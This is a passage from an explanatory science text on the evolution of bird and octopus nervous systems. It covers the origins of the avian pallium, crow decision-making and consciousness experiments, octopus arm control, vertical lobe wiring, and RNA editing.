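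Small cells should need less fuel, but von Eugen said in *Bird neurons use three times less glucose than mammalian neurons* (2022) that the saving is too large for size alone to explain. Temperature may contribute, because a warmer neuron uses less energy on each electrical impulse, and birds have body temperatures of 40 to 42 °C, compared with 36 to 37 °C in humans and rats. The exact mechanism is still unknown, according to Benke in the same article.

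The measurements came from pigeons. Crow neurons probably use just as little energy, though that is an extrapolation. If they do, low energy use can't explain why crows are cleverer than pigeons. It may be a general feature of birds that let the few lineages that benefited from having more neurons support large numbers of them.

### Karten and Puelles on the origin of the bird forebrain

The largest part of a bird's pallium is the dorsal ventricular ridge, or DVR, which reptiles also have. In the 1960s Harvey Karten, a neuroanatomist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, traced its connections in pigeons and later in owls, chickens and other birds. He found a circuit that closely resembled one in the neocortex.

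The circuit has three main steps. Signals from the eyes, for example, pass through the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to input neurons. These pass the signals to integrating neurons, which combine information and send it to output neurons. The output neurons carry the result to other parts of the brain. In the neocortex, the input neurons are in layer 4, the integrating neurons mostly in layers 2 and 3, and the output neurons in layers 5 and 6. In the DVR, three separate clumps of cells perform these roles.

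Karten concluded in 1969 that birds and mammals had inherited this circuit from their common ancestor. A few decades later Luis Puelles, an anatomist at the University of Murcia, compared embryos and argued that the neocortex and the DVR must have evolved separately because they grow from different parts of the embryo's pallium. The neocortex grows from the dorsal, or upper, region, and the DVR grows from regions lower down. In mammals, those lower regions produce other structures, including part of the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, and areas that process smell.

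Both arguments have a weak point. Similar wiring is good evidence of common descent only if evolution is unlikely to produce that wiring twice, and a circuit that combines sensory signals efficiently might well evolve more than once. Embryonic origin is reliable evidence only if cells from one region can't take over the role of cells from another. Neither method could settle the matter, and Quanta Magazine reports that each camp kept using its own for years. If Karten was right about common descent, the two circuits count as one case rather than two.

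### The three studies of February 2025

Three papers in the same issue of *Science* combined the two approaches by studying individual cells in embryos as well as adults. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) asked when and where the neurons of these circuits form in chicks, mice and geckos. They injected a chemical marker into chick embryos at four, six or eight days. Dividing cells take up the marker in their DNA, so the researchers could later find the neurons formed at each stage and see which part of the circuit they had joined.

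The similar adult circuits in birds and mammals develop in different sequences. Input neurons form first in the chick's DVR, but after other cortical neurons in mice. The last neurons to form in the mouse neocortex become integrating neurons, whereas the last ones in the part of the DVR that the team examined don't join the sensory circuit. The bird hyperpallium, which grows from the same embryonic region as the neocortex, follows a different order from both.

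In geckos, the circuit in the upper part of the pallium forms in the same order as the one in a mouse's neocortex, while the circuit in the DVR forms in the same order as a chick's. Geckos and mice could both have inherited the order they share, in which case the bird lineage changed it later. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues favour separate origins for the circuits, but they assume that homologous cells must share a developmental history. If development can change while the cells keep their ancestry, the timing is weaker evidence for separate origins.

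In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues recorded which genes were active in 91,829 cells from the pallium of adult chickens. They found 109 clusters of inhibitory neurons, which dampen activity in the cells they contact, and 120 clusters of excitatory neurons, which promote it. They then used three methods to look for matching cells in mice and a lizard.

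Nearly all of the chicken's main types of inhibitory neuron had a clear counterpart in mice, as did some excitatory neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Most other excitatory neurons had diverged, but a group in the mesopallium, part of the bird's DVR, resembled neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex closely enough for Zaremba and colleagues to call them homologous. Rueda-Alaña's team noticed the same resemblance.

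The chicken atlas also weakens the rule that a cell's embryonic origin determines its type. Neurons in the hyperpallium and in the nidopallium, which is part of the DVR, start in different regions of the embryo, but their patterns of gene activity partly converge late in development. This makes it easier to see how similar circuits could evolve twice. It also makes embryonic origin a less reliable test of ancestry, which is a problem for Puelles's side.

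These two studies aren't fully independent, because the neurobiologist Fernando García-Moreno helped lead both (University of the Basque Country, *Birds Have Developed Complex Brains Independently from Mammals*, 2025).

Enhancers are stretches of DNA that help determine which genes a cell switches on, and each type of cell uses its own combination. In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025) trained deep-learning models to recognise these combinations, then used the models to compare cell types across species. Inhibitory neurons and the brain's supporting cells matched well between birds and mammals. They also found that chickens, mice and humans share some of the control sequences that influence the neocortex or the DVR. This looks like deep homology, as with *Pax6* and the camera eye.

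Experts disagreed about whether the findings supported Karten or Puelles. Maria Tosches, who wrote a commentary on the papers for *Science*, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right. Güntürkün, once a postdoctoral researcher in Karten's laboratory, thought the findings fitted Karten's ideas better, and García-Moreno said that both men were right. Much of this disagreement seems to be about which level of homology counts. Karten's observation that the circuits are alike has held up well, but his inference that birds and mammals inherited the whole circuit has not, because most of its excitatory neurons differ in origin and gene activity. Still, some of the cell types and control sequences probably are inherited, so the circuits did not evolve entirely independently either.

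In 2026, *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* still described the competing models as unresolved. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, from the same year, examined a turtle and a gecko and found features of the DVR consistent with its presence in the common ancestor of reptiles, birds and mammals. If that ancestor had a DVR, mammals must have lost it or turned it into something else. But turtles and geckos are both reptiles, so the features they share could have evolved after the reptile line split from the mammal line.

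None of the three *Science* papers measured intelligence. All three studied chickens, not crows or parrots, and Rueda-Alaña's team looked at sensory circuits. The papers are therefore good evidence that birds and mammals evolved much of their sensory circuitry separately. The extra associative neurons that distinguish crows from chickens presumably evolved much later, within the bird lineage.

### Four features that may be hard to replace

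Güntürkün and colleagues describe studies that found layers and columns of neurons throughout the sensory areas of the bird pallium, which make up more than half of its volume. The repeating circuits in these areas are nearly identical in pigeons and barn owls, which are only distantly related. They resemble mammalian circuits, but the bird's input layer receives far more feedback from the rest of the circuit.

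The associative areas have no such layers. They include the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), a region towards the back of the bird forebrain with functions like those of the prefrontal cortex. Layers may be a good way to map what the eyes, ears and skin detect, but the unlayered NCL helps crows apply rules and hold items in working memory.

Güntürkün and colleagues propose four features that complex cognition may require, after ruling out a large brain and a fully layered cortex. These include a large number of associative neurons and an area, like the NCL or prefrontal cortex, that connects widely with other associative areas and with areas that prepare movement. Neurons in the NCL respond to categories such as "long" and "short", to numbers including zero, and to abstract rules.

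The list also includes a dense supply of dopamine to associative areas. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that signals which actions succeeded and helps the brain select relevant information. Both the NCL and the prefrontal cortex receive more dopamine-releasing fibres than any other part of the pallium.

The remaining feature is that activity during working memory comes in short bursts at different rhythms. The bursts are visible on single trials, but when researchers average many trials, neurons that hold a memory seem to fire steadily. Fast gamma bursts accompany the storing of a new item, while slower beta bursts are more involved in control and suppress the gamma bursts. Researchers have recorded similar patterns in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys and the NCL of crows.

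Güntürkün and colleagues call their list speculative, and it is stronger as a set of hypotheses than as a list of requirements. Pigeons have an NCL with a rich dopamine supply, and even crocodiles have a tiny one, so these two features can't be sufficient for crow-like intelligence. They also didn't arise with it, because the ancestor of crocodiles and birds probably had them already. They could still be necessary, but two lineages are weak evidence for that. The number of associative neurons has better support because it varies among birds in roughly the way the theory predicts. Researchers would need to compare quick and slow learners among closely related birds to test the working-memory pattern in the same way.

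In mammals, the hippocampus and cortex interact during sleep to strengthen memories, and a connection between the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex helps retrieve them. Birds lack this connection and several of the sleep rhythms involved. A brain-scanning study of sleeping pigeons found no activation of the hippocampus, though many other regions were active. Yet birds that store food have some of the best memories of any animals, and they depend on the hippocampus to find their stores. Excellent long-term memory evidently doesn't require consolidating memories the way mammals do.

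### How a crow decides which way dots are moving

An experiment from October 2026 shows how similar the activity in the two kinds of brain can be. Philipp Schmidbauer and Andreas Nieder, neurobiologists at the University of Tübingen, gave two carrion crows a task that earlier researchers had used with monkeys and humans. Some white dots on a black screen drifted together to the left or right, while the rest moved at random. When the crow was ready, it pecked a target on the left or right to show which way it judged the dots to be moving, and it got a mealworm if it was correct.

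Daily Baltic's *Carrion crows make decisions twice as fast as primates* (2026) reports that crows judging the direction of moving dots were right 56 to 57% of the time when only 3% of the dots moved together, and almost every time when the direction was obvious. They responded in 235 milliseconds on average, about half the time that monkeys and humans take. The university's press release, idw's *Krähen entscheiden doppelt so schnell wie Menschen und Affen* (2026), confirms the average time, the near-perfect accuracy on clear trials and the sample of two birds.

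The standard explanation of such decisions is that the brain adds up evidence until it has enough. One glimpse of the dots is unreliable because random motion may happen to favour the wrong side, but over time these accidents tend to cancel out. In its simplest form, the theory describes a running total, *E*, which starts at zero and changes from moment to moment:

new *E* = old *E* + (*k* × *C* × time step) + random noise

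Here *C* is the share of dots moving together, with a plus sign for rightward motion and a minus sign for leftward, and *k* is how efficiently the animal uses this information. The animal chooses right when *E* rises to a threshold, *A*, and left when it falls to −*A*. A high threshold makes decisions slow and accurate, and a low one makes them fast and error-prone. Ignoring the sign of *C* and measuring *E* in units that set the noise to a standard size, the theory gives:

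chance of a correct choice = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × *k* × *A* × *C*))

The crows' score of about 56.5% at a *C* of 0.03 implies that *k* × *A* is about 4.4. With that value, the formula predicts about 85% correct when a fifth of the dots move together and 99% when half do. This rough calculation uses only one level of difficulty, but it shows how one rule can produce both near-chance and near-perfect scores. In the conference summary *Neurons in the crow NCL accumulate evidence during rapid decision-making*, Schmidbauer (2026) reports that a model of this kind described the birds' behaviour well.

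The researchers then implanted electrodes in the NCL and recorded 248 neurons while the crows did the task. About 70 milliseconds after the dots started moving, the neurons' activity began to differ according to direction. As expected of *E*, it built up towards a threshold, with firing rates that depended on the strength of the motion, and reached about the same level whenever the crow responded. The activity also predicted the crow's choice on error trials and on trials where all the dots moved at random, so the activity didn't simply reflect what was on the screen.

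The recordings don't prove that the NCL makes the decision. It may receive the running total from another area, and researchers would have to disrupt the NCL's activity during the task to find out. Rightward motion always required a peck on the right, so some of the rising activity could also be preparation for the movement.

The comparison of speeds between crows and humans is less secure than the recordings. Live Science's *Crows may make lightning-fast decisions, sometimes twice as fast as humans* notes that the human figures come from earlier studies. *Two Crows Took a Classic Psychology Test* (Cockerill, 2026) reports that each crow had more than 100 training sessions before the main data collection. Differences in practice, rewards, dot patterns, the way of responding or the mix of easy and hard trials could all change the average. The 235 milliseconds also includes the time signals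 take to travel from the eye and the time needed to move the beak, both of which may be shorter in a small animal.

The crows might also have scored higher if they had used a higher threshold and responded more slowly. Their accuracy held up when they responded quickly, but the simple theory predicts this for any animal with a fixed threshold, because *E* reaches the threshold sooner on some trials than on others by chance. A fairer comparison would use identical displays for crows and monkeys and estimate the threshold, the efficiency and the travel time separately for each species.

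Nieder suggests that birds evolved to make fast decisions because they have to manoeuvre in flight and aim their beaks at food. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover Crows Make Decisions Twice As Fast as Humans* (2026) presents this as a possibility, and evidence from one species can't confirm it. Tests on birds that fly very differently, or not at all, would show whether decision speed is related to flight.

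It is also unclear whether birds and mammals evolved this process separately. Schmidbauer's summary describes its principles as "conserved", which suggests inheritance, whereas Nieder told Live Science that similar solutions may have evolved independently. The experiment doesn't show which is right. Adding up noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold is such an efficient way to choose between two options that many nervous systems might use it, including those of animals with little ability to solve new problems.

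### Neurons that follow what a crow reports seeing

Six years earlier, Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert (2020) had used a task that did separate a crow's judgement from its movement. In *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird*, they trained two carrion crows to report whether they had seen a grey shape, which appeared for 300 milliseconds in half of the trials. The screen then stayed black for two and a half seconds before a coloured square signalled how to answer. If the square was red, the crow had to move its head if it had seen the shape and keep still if it hadn't. If the square was blue, the rule was reversed. The crow couldn't plan its movement during the wait because it didn't know which colour would come.

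The most informative trials used shapes so faint that the crows reported them only about half the time. The image was the same on each of these trials, so a difference in neural activity between "yes" and "no" answers had to come from the crow. Together the birds completed about 41,000 trials, which gave the researchers plenty of both answers.

The team recorded 488 neurons in the NCL, and 262 of them responded selectively during the task. Güntürkün (2021) explains in *The conscious crow* that these fell into two groups. Some fired as soon as the shape appeared and followed its brightness, but were only weakly related to the crow's answer. Others fired mainly during the wait, and their activity predicted the answer even when the crow wrongly reported a shape on a blank screen.

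The University of Tübingen reported in *Tübingen researchers show conscious processes in birds' brains for the first time* (2020) that the neurons stayed silent when the crow saw nothing. Wagener and Nieder corrected this in *Conscious Experience of Stimulus Presence and Absence Is Actively Encoded by Neurons*, a later analysis of the same recordings. They found that some neurons fired more when the crow reported a shape and others fired more when it reported none. The two groups were about equally selective, so the crow's brain seems to register "nothing there" as a judgement in its own right.

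These results are good evidence that a crow forms an internal judgement about what it saw, keeps it for a few seconds and can then use it under either of two rules. They don't establish that the crow has an experience of seeing. Nieder and colleagues call the activity an "empirical marker" of consciousness, but the university's release went too far in saying they had demonstrated that crows have subjective experience. Random fluctuations in the visual signal might push some faint shapes over a threshold, and the crow would then remember the outcome. This would produce the same recordings whether or not the crow experienced anything.

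The same objection applies to experiments on monkeys, which also can't describe what they see. Researchers associate this kind of activity with awareness because of humans' descriptions of what they see. Anyone who extends that inference to monkeys but not to crows needs a reason for the difference. The reason might be that monkeys are our closer relatives and have a neocortex, but that assumes part of what the experiment was meant to test.

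The strength of the crow result as evidence also depends on one's theory of consciousness. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a central network broadcasts it to many specialised parts of the brain. Güntürkün argues that the bird pallium has a suitable network, with the NCL as its largest hub, and that the two stages of activity match the theory's predictions. The result is weaker evidence for someone who thinks consciousness requires more than broadcasting. Güntürkün also doubts that the experiment rules out a role for cortex, because the NCL works with signals from sensory areas that have cortex-like layers.

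If crows are conscious in this sense, birds and mammals may have inherited the capacity from their common ancestor or evolved it separately. Nieder considers both possible. Running the same test on reptiles and more kinds of birds would help decide between them, but many of these animals might never learn the changing rules, and we would learn little from their failure about what they see.

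## How the octopus divides control between brain and arms

An octopus arm has no bones or joints and can bend, twist, stretch or shorten anywhere along its length, whereas a crow's wing bends only at its joints, which leaves the crow's brain a limited number of angles to control. *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* reports that each of the eight arms also has between 200 and 300 suckers that can move separately. More than half of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, which has encouraged the popular idea that each arm has a mind of its own.

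### Eight arms without bones

An octopus arm has no bones, so its muscles can pull only against one another. Some run along the arm, some across it and some diagonally. Muscle keeps the same volume when it contracts, so an arm that squeezes itself thinner must get longer. If the lengthwise muscles on one side shorten while the crosswise muscles keep the arm's thickness steady, the arm bends towards that side. Biologists call this kind of structure a muscular hydrostat. The human tongue is another example.

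One measure of how hard a limb is to control is its degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways it can move. A human arm has seven from shoulder to wrist. A 25-centimetre octopus arm has 100 if it is modelled roughly as 25 short pieces that can each bend in two directions, twist and change length. All eight arms together have 800, without counting the suckers, and a real arm can bend in far more than 25 places.

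The octopus's brain has too few outgoing nerve fibres to control the arms' motor neurons, the cells that make muscles contract, one by one. Zullo, Eichenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Motor control pathways in the nervous system of Octopus vulgaris arm*, cite an older estimate of about 380,000 motor neurons in each arm. The brain would need about three million outgoing fibres to have one for every motor neuron, but the usual count is only about 32,000. Zullo and colleagues don't specify whether that count is for one arm or all eight. If it is for one arm, there are about 12 motor neurons for every fibre, and if it is for all eight, there are about 95.

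Distance also causes delays. Zullo and colleagues found that signals travel along the arm at 2.5 to 3 metres a second, so they take almost a tenth of a second to cover 25 centimetres. If the brain had to correct a slipping sucker near the tip, the signals' round trip would take nearly a fifth of a second, plus the brain's processing time. Octopus nerve fibres lack myelin, the insulating sheath that speeds up many vertebrate nerve signals, so they need to be thicker to carry signals faster. But hundreds of thousands of thick fibres would leave less room in each arm for muscle.

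### Where the neurons are

An octopus has about 500 million neurons. Most of the counts still in use come from the British zoologist J. Z. Young, who estimated them in the 1960s and 70s from tissue samples of the common octopus.

| Part of the nervous system | Approximate number of neurons |
|---|---|
| Central brain, without the optic lobes | 45–50 million |
| Vertical lobe (part of the central brain) | 25 million |
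| Optic lobes | 130 million |
| Nerve cords of the eight arms | 320–350 million |

The figure for the optic lobes, which process vision, comes from subtracting one published count from another. Zullo and colleagues report Young's count as 180 million neurons in the "central brain", whereas Carls-Diamante (2022), in *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?*, gives the brain 45 to 50 million. The larger number makes sense only if it includes the optic lobes. The brain has more than a third of the octopus's neurons with the optic lobes included and about a tenth without them.

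This ambiguity makes some comparisons confusing. *Neuronal segmentation in cephalopod arms* (Olson, Schulz and Ragsdale, 2024) states that the nerve cords in the arms have four times as many neurons as the central brain. By the counts in the table, the ratio should be about two if the brain count includes the optic lobes and about seven if it doesn't.

The central brain is a ring of fused nerve clusters around the gullet, inside a capsule of cartilage. It has up to 24 lobes in octopuses, compared with 12 in *Nautilus* (Ponte, Taite and colleagues, 2021, *Cerebrotypes in Cephalopods*). A thick nerve cord runs from the brain down the middle of each arm and widens opposite every sucker. Several thinner cords run through the surrounding muscle, and each sucker has its own small cluster of neurons.

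*Cephalopod Brains* compares the arm's nerve cord to a vertebrate's spinal cord. Anatomists count the spinal cord as part of the central nervous system but usually count the arm cords as peripheral, so the common statement that most of an octopus's nervous system is "peripheral" depends partly on a naming convention. The arms still have an unusually large share of the neurons, because a human spinal cord contains only a tiny fraction of the human total.

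The higher parts of the octopus brain also seem to lack a map of the body. In the human motor cortex, different patches control the hand, the face and the leg, and a small electrical current in one patch moves the part it controls. When researchers stimulated the higher motor centres of an octopus, they got whole actions, such as the extension of several arms at once. Ponte and colleagues list one exception, the lobes that control the colour cells in the skin. *Cephalopod Behavior*, a review, also describes a mapped region in the squid brain, so such maps may be more common than researchers once thought.

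### A reach from command to movement

When an octopus sees a crab and reaches for it, signals from its eyes pass through the optic lobes to the central brain. Carls-Diamante explains that the brain selects a behaviour and starts or stops it, while the arm's nervous system contains the details of how to carry it out.

As the arm extends, a bend forms and travels towards the tip, and the part behind it straightens and stiffens. *Organization of octopus arm movements* (1996) adjusted for speed and distance and found that the bend accelerated and slowed in the same pattern each time, even when the octopus wasn't reaching for anything. When an octopus extended two arms together, both followed the same pattern.

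A reach is so uniform that the brain has little to specify. *Embodied Organization of Octopus vulgaris Morphology, Vision, and Locomotion* describes the movement with three or four settings. Two set the direction of the base of the arm, one controls the travelling bend, and a fourth may set how much the arm lengthens.

Sumbre, Gutfreund and colleagues (2001), in *Control of octopus arm extension by a peripheral motor program*, tested whether the arm can produce the rest of the movement without the brain. They cut the connection between arm and brain, then stimulated the arm mechanically or electrically. The arm extended almost exactly as it does in an intact octopus. Even in an amputated arm, a short burst of electrical pulses to the main nerve tract triggered the extension. Such a burst can't set the firing times of thousands of motor neurons, so the arm's own circuits must have supplied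 the sequence.

This is strong evidence that the arm contains the program for a reach, but not that an arm can choose to reach for something, because the experimenters provided the trigger and the arm had no target. The result also may not apply to all octopus arm movements. According to *Octopus arms exhibit exceptional flexibility*, researchers have described simplified programs of this kind for only two movements, reaching and fetching. In fetching, the arm temporarily stiffens into three sections with bends between them, a little like a human arm, and brings food to the mouth. Nobody has described in a comparable way how an octopus gropes inside a crevice.

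Octopuses can start a bend almost anywhere along an arm, so some mechanism must determine where each bend starts. In the simplest one, each stretch of arm would have its own fibres from the brain, which neuroscientists call labelled lines. Zullo and colleagues tested this idea on 19 pieces of arm from common octopuses. They exposed the nerve cord, leaving a small strip of muscle attached to its middle. They then stimulated the main tract at points up to 30 millimetres from the strip and measured how strong the stimulus had to be to make the muscle contract.

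Stimulating the tract worked about equally well on either side of the strip, and distance made no clear difference. If each fibre ended at its own stretch of arm, the fibres for the strip would come from the direction of the brain and stop there, so stimulation on the side nearer the tip should have had little effect. Zullo and colleagues concluded that many command fibres run a long way down the arm and contact motor neurons as they pass.

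A signal on a fibre like this reaches many places at once, so where a bend starts probably depends on which combination of fibres is active and on the state of the arm's own circuits. But the experiment covered only a short part of the arm, so it doesn't show whether some fibres serve the outer half and others the inner half.

### Segments in the nerve cord

In a 2025 *Nature Communications* paper, Olson and colleagues reported a finer division within the cord. In the California two-spot octopus, the cell bodies of the cord's neurons form a long row of segments, with nerves and blood vessels passing through the gaps between them. The segments get narrower as the suckers get smaller, so there are about 7.5 segments per sucker along the whole arm. An arm with 200 suckers would have about 1,500 segments.

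Neighbouring segments of an octopus's arm must work together to control its muscle. Olson and colleagues traced the nerves that leave through the gaps between segments and found that nerves from neighbouring gaps take different routes into the muscle. It takes the nerves from several gaps to reach all the muscle around the arm. This overlap could help a bend pass smoothly from one part of the arm to the next. Many robots and computer models inspired by octopuses instead divide the arm into identical units, each controlling its own slice.

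Each sucker has something like a map in the arm's nerve cord. Nerves from neighbouring parts of the sucker's rim enter the cord next to each other and stay in order inside it. The cord could use this arrangement to detect which side of a sucker has touched something and to pass an object from one sucker to the next.

A comparison with squid links the segments to suckers. A squid's arms have about 4.5 segments per sucker. Its two long tentacles have suckers only at their ends, and Olson and colleagues found clear segments there but only indistinct ones in the bare stalks. Squid and octopuses may have inherited the basic pattern from their common ancestor, which lived about 270 million years ago, and adapted it to different ways of hunting.

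Segments provide local control, but reaching requires coordination along the whole arm. *Multiple Longitudinal Tracts in the Cephalopod Arm Sensorimotor System* (Olson and Ragsdale, 2026) reports bundles of fibres that could provide this coordination. Four run lengthwise through the inner part of the arm's nerve cord, two on the side nearest the suckers and two on the opposite side. The main tract to the brain also seems to contain fibres that begin and end within the arm. Similar internal connections in the vertebrate spinal cord help to coordinate the limbs.

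These two anatomical studies show which routes a signal could take, but not what happens during a reach. Recordings have only begun to fill this gap. *In vivo electrophysiology recordings and computational modeling can predict octopus arm movement* recorded neurons in a detached arm that still responded to stimulation. The number of impulses in the first tenth of a second helped predict how the arm would move. This is useful, but still far from explaining how 1,500 segments produce a travelling bend.

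### Guiding one arm through a maze

The severed-arm experiments might suggest that the brain only starts movements and keeps little track of what the arms are doing. The zoologist Martin Wells came close to this view. He thought an octopus would need an exceptional computing mechanism to track a soft arm's position, and wrote that there was "no evidence that such a system exists". Octopuses had also repeatedly failed tasks that required combining sight, reward and the location of an arm.

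In *Octopus vulgaris uses visual information to determine the location of its arm*, Gutnick, Byrne and colleagues (2011) trained octopuses to push one arm up through a tube, out of the water, and into one of three transparent compartments. A visual mark showed which compartment held the food. Because the arm left the water, the octopus couldn't follow the taste of the food through the water to the right compartment. The octopuses learned to guide the arm to the marked compartment and retrieve the food.

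This shows that visual information reaching the brain can direct a complex movement by one arm. It doesn't establish that the brain follows the arm's progress. The octopus might look at the maze, select a suitable command and leave the arm to carry it out. *Hand hand hand hand hand hand hand hand* (2011), a commentary on the experiment, suggested testing this by letting the octopus see the food only briefly, or by moving the food after the arm had entered the tube.

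Gutnick's team later hid the arm completely, so any information about what it was doing had to come from the arm itself. They reported the work in *Use of Peripheral Sensory Information for Central Nervous Control of Arm Movement* (2020), and the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), where Gutnick had worked, describes the two tests in *Do octopuses’ arms have a mind of their own?*.

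In one test, six octopuses each put an arm into an opaque, Y-shaped maze. Some could always get food on the left, and others on the right. A net blocked the food on the other side, so smell didn't show which side was correct. Five of the six learned which way to push.

In the other test, one branch was rough and the other smooth, and the correct texture could be on either side. Six other octopuses took this test, and again five learned the task. The octopuses that had to learn a direction shot the arm straight down one branch, while those that had to learn a texture felt their way along slowly and sometimes switched sides.

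The octopuses could then solve the mazes with arms they hadn't used before. If each arm learned separately, a new arm would have had to learn the task from the beginning. According to OIST, Gutnick concluded that the learning takes place in the brain, which then makes what it has learned available to every arm.

This argument has a possible gap, because the arms are directly connected to each other. Neuroscience News' *Unique Features of Octopus Create an Entirely New Way of Designing a Nervous System* summarises a study by Kuuspalu and colleagues that followed nerve cords out of the top of each arm. The cords bypass the two nearest arms and join the third one along. In principle, something learned in one arm could spread to others by this route. But the brain is the more likely place for the memory, because no one has found a memory store in the arms, while the brain has lobes that researchers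 have long associated with learning by touch. Ponte and colleagues note that these lobes are larger in octopuses than in squid and cuttlefish, which rely less on feeling things with their arms.

### Does each arm have a mind of its own?

In Popular Science's *Why every arm of an octopus moves with a mind of its own*, Olson says the segments of the arm's nerve cord allow local processing, so the brain doesn't have to control every movement. The evidence supports this, but not the headline's claim that each arm has its own mind.

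Besides reaching, a severed octopus arm will accept food and reject food that tastes bitter, according to *Designing Brains for Pain*. These responses don't show that the arm has a mind. Few people would say that a frog's hind leg has one, yet a frog whose brain has been disconnected can still use that leg to wipe an irritant off its skin, because a fixed circuit can produce a well-organised response to a stimulus.

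If having a mind means being intelligent, showing that an octopus arm has its own mind would require evidence that an isolated arm can learn. The experiments on severed arms tested built-in responses, and the maze experiments suggest that learning happens in the brain. Gutnick's summary, "one brain and eight very clever arms", fits the results fairly well, although "clever" overstates the ability needed for a reach that electrical stimulation can trigger.

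One could still ask whether an arm feels anything. The experiments described here can't answer that, since they measured movement and learning.

The octopus has a central brain that learns and selects actions, so it is weaker evidence for intelligence without a centre than people often suppose. It does show that a central brain can leave far more of the control of movement to local circuits, in this case in the arms, than a primate's brain does, and can direct a limb without a detailed map of the body in its higher motor centres.

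### The learning circuit in the vertical lobe

The vertical lobe, at the top of the octopus brain, is the part most closely tied to learning and memory, especially visual learning. It has about half of the central brain's neurons. To find out how these neurons connect, Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues (*Connectomics of the Octopus vulgaris vertical lobe*, 2023) cut a tiny block of the lobe into 892 slices, each 30 millionths of a millimetre thick. They photographed the slices with an electron microscope and, with the help of computers, traced 516 cells and fibres from slice to slice.

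About 1.8 million fibres bring information into the vertical lobe from the neighbouring superior frontal lobe. The visual fibres carry features that other parts of the brain have extracted from the image. Each fibre contacts two kinds of small neuron, which Bidel and colleagues call simple and complex amacrine cells.

Simple cells make up 89.3% of the cells in the lobe, or about 22.3 million. Almost every simple cell the team examined had a single fibre as its main input. There are 1.8 million fibres, so each supplies about 12 simple cells on average. The circuit therefore spreads each incoming signal over about a dozen cells without mixing it with others.

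The junction between a fibre and a simple cell is probably where the octopus stores a memory. In earlier experiments on slices of living brain, intense activity made the fibre release more of its chemical messenger, glutamate, at this junction for a long time afterwards. Neuroscientists call such a lasting increase long-term potentiation. It also occurs in the mammalian hippocampus, where the best-known form depends on the NMDA receptor, but the octopus version doesn't need this receptor. Nitric oxide seems to sustain the increase by reactivating the enzyme that makes nitric oxide.

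Complex cells are much rarer, at 1.6% of the total, or about 400,000. Each one receives dozens or hundreds of inputs from both the fibres and the simple cells. Bidel and colleagues think that complex cells measure the overall level of activity and reduce the output accordingly.

Both kinds of cell send signals to about 65,000 large neurons, which carry the output of the lobe. There are nearly 400 small cells for each of these output neurons. On one stretch of an output neuron, 160 of the 184 synapses came from simple cells and only 6 from complex cells. The 6 were evenly spread, which would suit cells that reduce activity across a whole branch of the neuron.

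A made-up example shows how the parts might work together. Suppose an octopus gets food after seeing a shape, A, that activates 100 fibres. Learning doubles the strength of the junctions on those fibres, so the next time A appears, they send 200 units of excitation to an output neuron instead of 100. Another shape, B, also activates 100 fibres but shares 50 of them with A, so it produces 50 × 2 + 50 × 1 = 150 units. An unfamiliar shape, C, activates 100 fibres but shares none with A, so it produces 100 units.

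All three shapes activate the same number of fibres. If the complex cells respond to this overall activity by subtracting 100 units for each shape, the totals become 100 for A, 50 for B and 0 for C. The output neuron then responds strongly to the shape that led to food, weakly to the similar one and not at all to the unfamiliar one.

The circuit must also receive a signal that an action turned out well or badly. Bidel and colleagues found two networks of fibres with large chemical-filled swellings that might carry information about reward and punishment. Another set of fibres contacts only the complex cells and resembles nerve endings that earlier anatomists thought might signal pain. These roles are guesses based on the fibres' appearance and connections.

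Signals in the circuit travel almost entirely in one direction, from the incoming fibres to the output neurons. In the traced block, feedback loops were rarer than they would be if connections ran in random directions. The chemicals released by the other networks could still provide feedback, since they can spread without passing through ordinary synapses.

Learning circuits commonly spread signals over many cells and then gather them onto a few. In *Cellular and synaptic organization of the Octopus vertical lobe* (2025), Bidel and colleagues compare the vertical lobe with two such circuits, the mammalian cerebellum and the mushroom bodies of insects. In the cerebellum and mushroom bodies, a cell in the large middle layer usually combines several inputs and can respond to a particular combination, such as two smells together. A simple cell in the vertical lobe has only one main input, so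 any combining has to happen in the complex cells or the output neurons.

It isn't obvious why an octopus needs 12 cells that all receive the same signal. If they passed it on unchanged, a single branching fibre would be enough. The 12 cells may connect to different output neurons, so that learning could link the same visual feature to several responses separately. The traced block is too small to test this, because most of the cells extend beyond it.

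*Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain* found that gene activity in vertical lobe cells bears some resemblance to that in the main neurons of a fruit fly's mushroom bodies. This may reflect deep homology, in which both animals inherited the same genetic machinery from a common ancestor, or the cells may have come to use similar genes independently because they do similar jobs.

In the wiring study, Bidel and colleagues calculated the number of each type of cell by multiplying its proportion in their block by Young's older total of 25 million, so any error in that total also affects their numbers. The main block came from one part of one lobule, although a smaller sample from another lobule showed the same kinds of connections. The wiring supports the proposed account of learning, but to confirm it, researchers would need to record from simple and complex cells while an octopus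 learns.

### RNA editing and a broken ribosome

Two unusual features of how octopus cells make proteins have prompted claims about intelligence. To make a protein, a cell copies a gene from DNA into RNA, and a molecular machine called a ribosome joins amino acids in the order the RNA specifies.

In RNA editing, enzymes change individual letters of the RNA before the ribosome reads it, so one gene can produce several versions of a protein. O'Brien and colleagues report that octopuses, squid and cuttlefish edit more than half of their protein-coding RNA transcripts. *Nautilus* and other molluscs don't edit as large a share.

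O'Brien and colleagues give two figures for the share of RNA edits that change an amino acid in the protein. It is 65% across octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, and 11 to 13% in the nervous tissue of the two-spot octopus, compared with less than 1% in mammals. The first two figures probably describe different sets of edits, with the lower one including RNA that doesn't code for protein. Either way, edits change proteins far more often in these animals than in mammals.

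Many of the edits affect protocadherins, proteins that help neurons recognise one another as the nervous system develops. The octopus also has unusually many protocadherin genes. Editing may therefore help to build or adjust a complicated nervous system.

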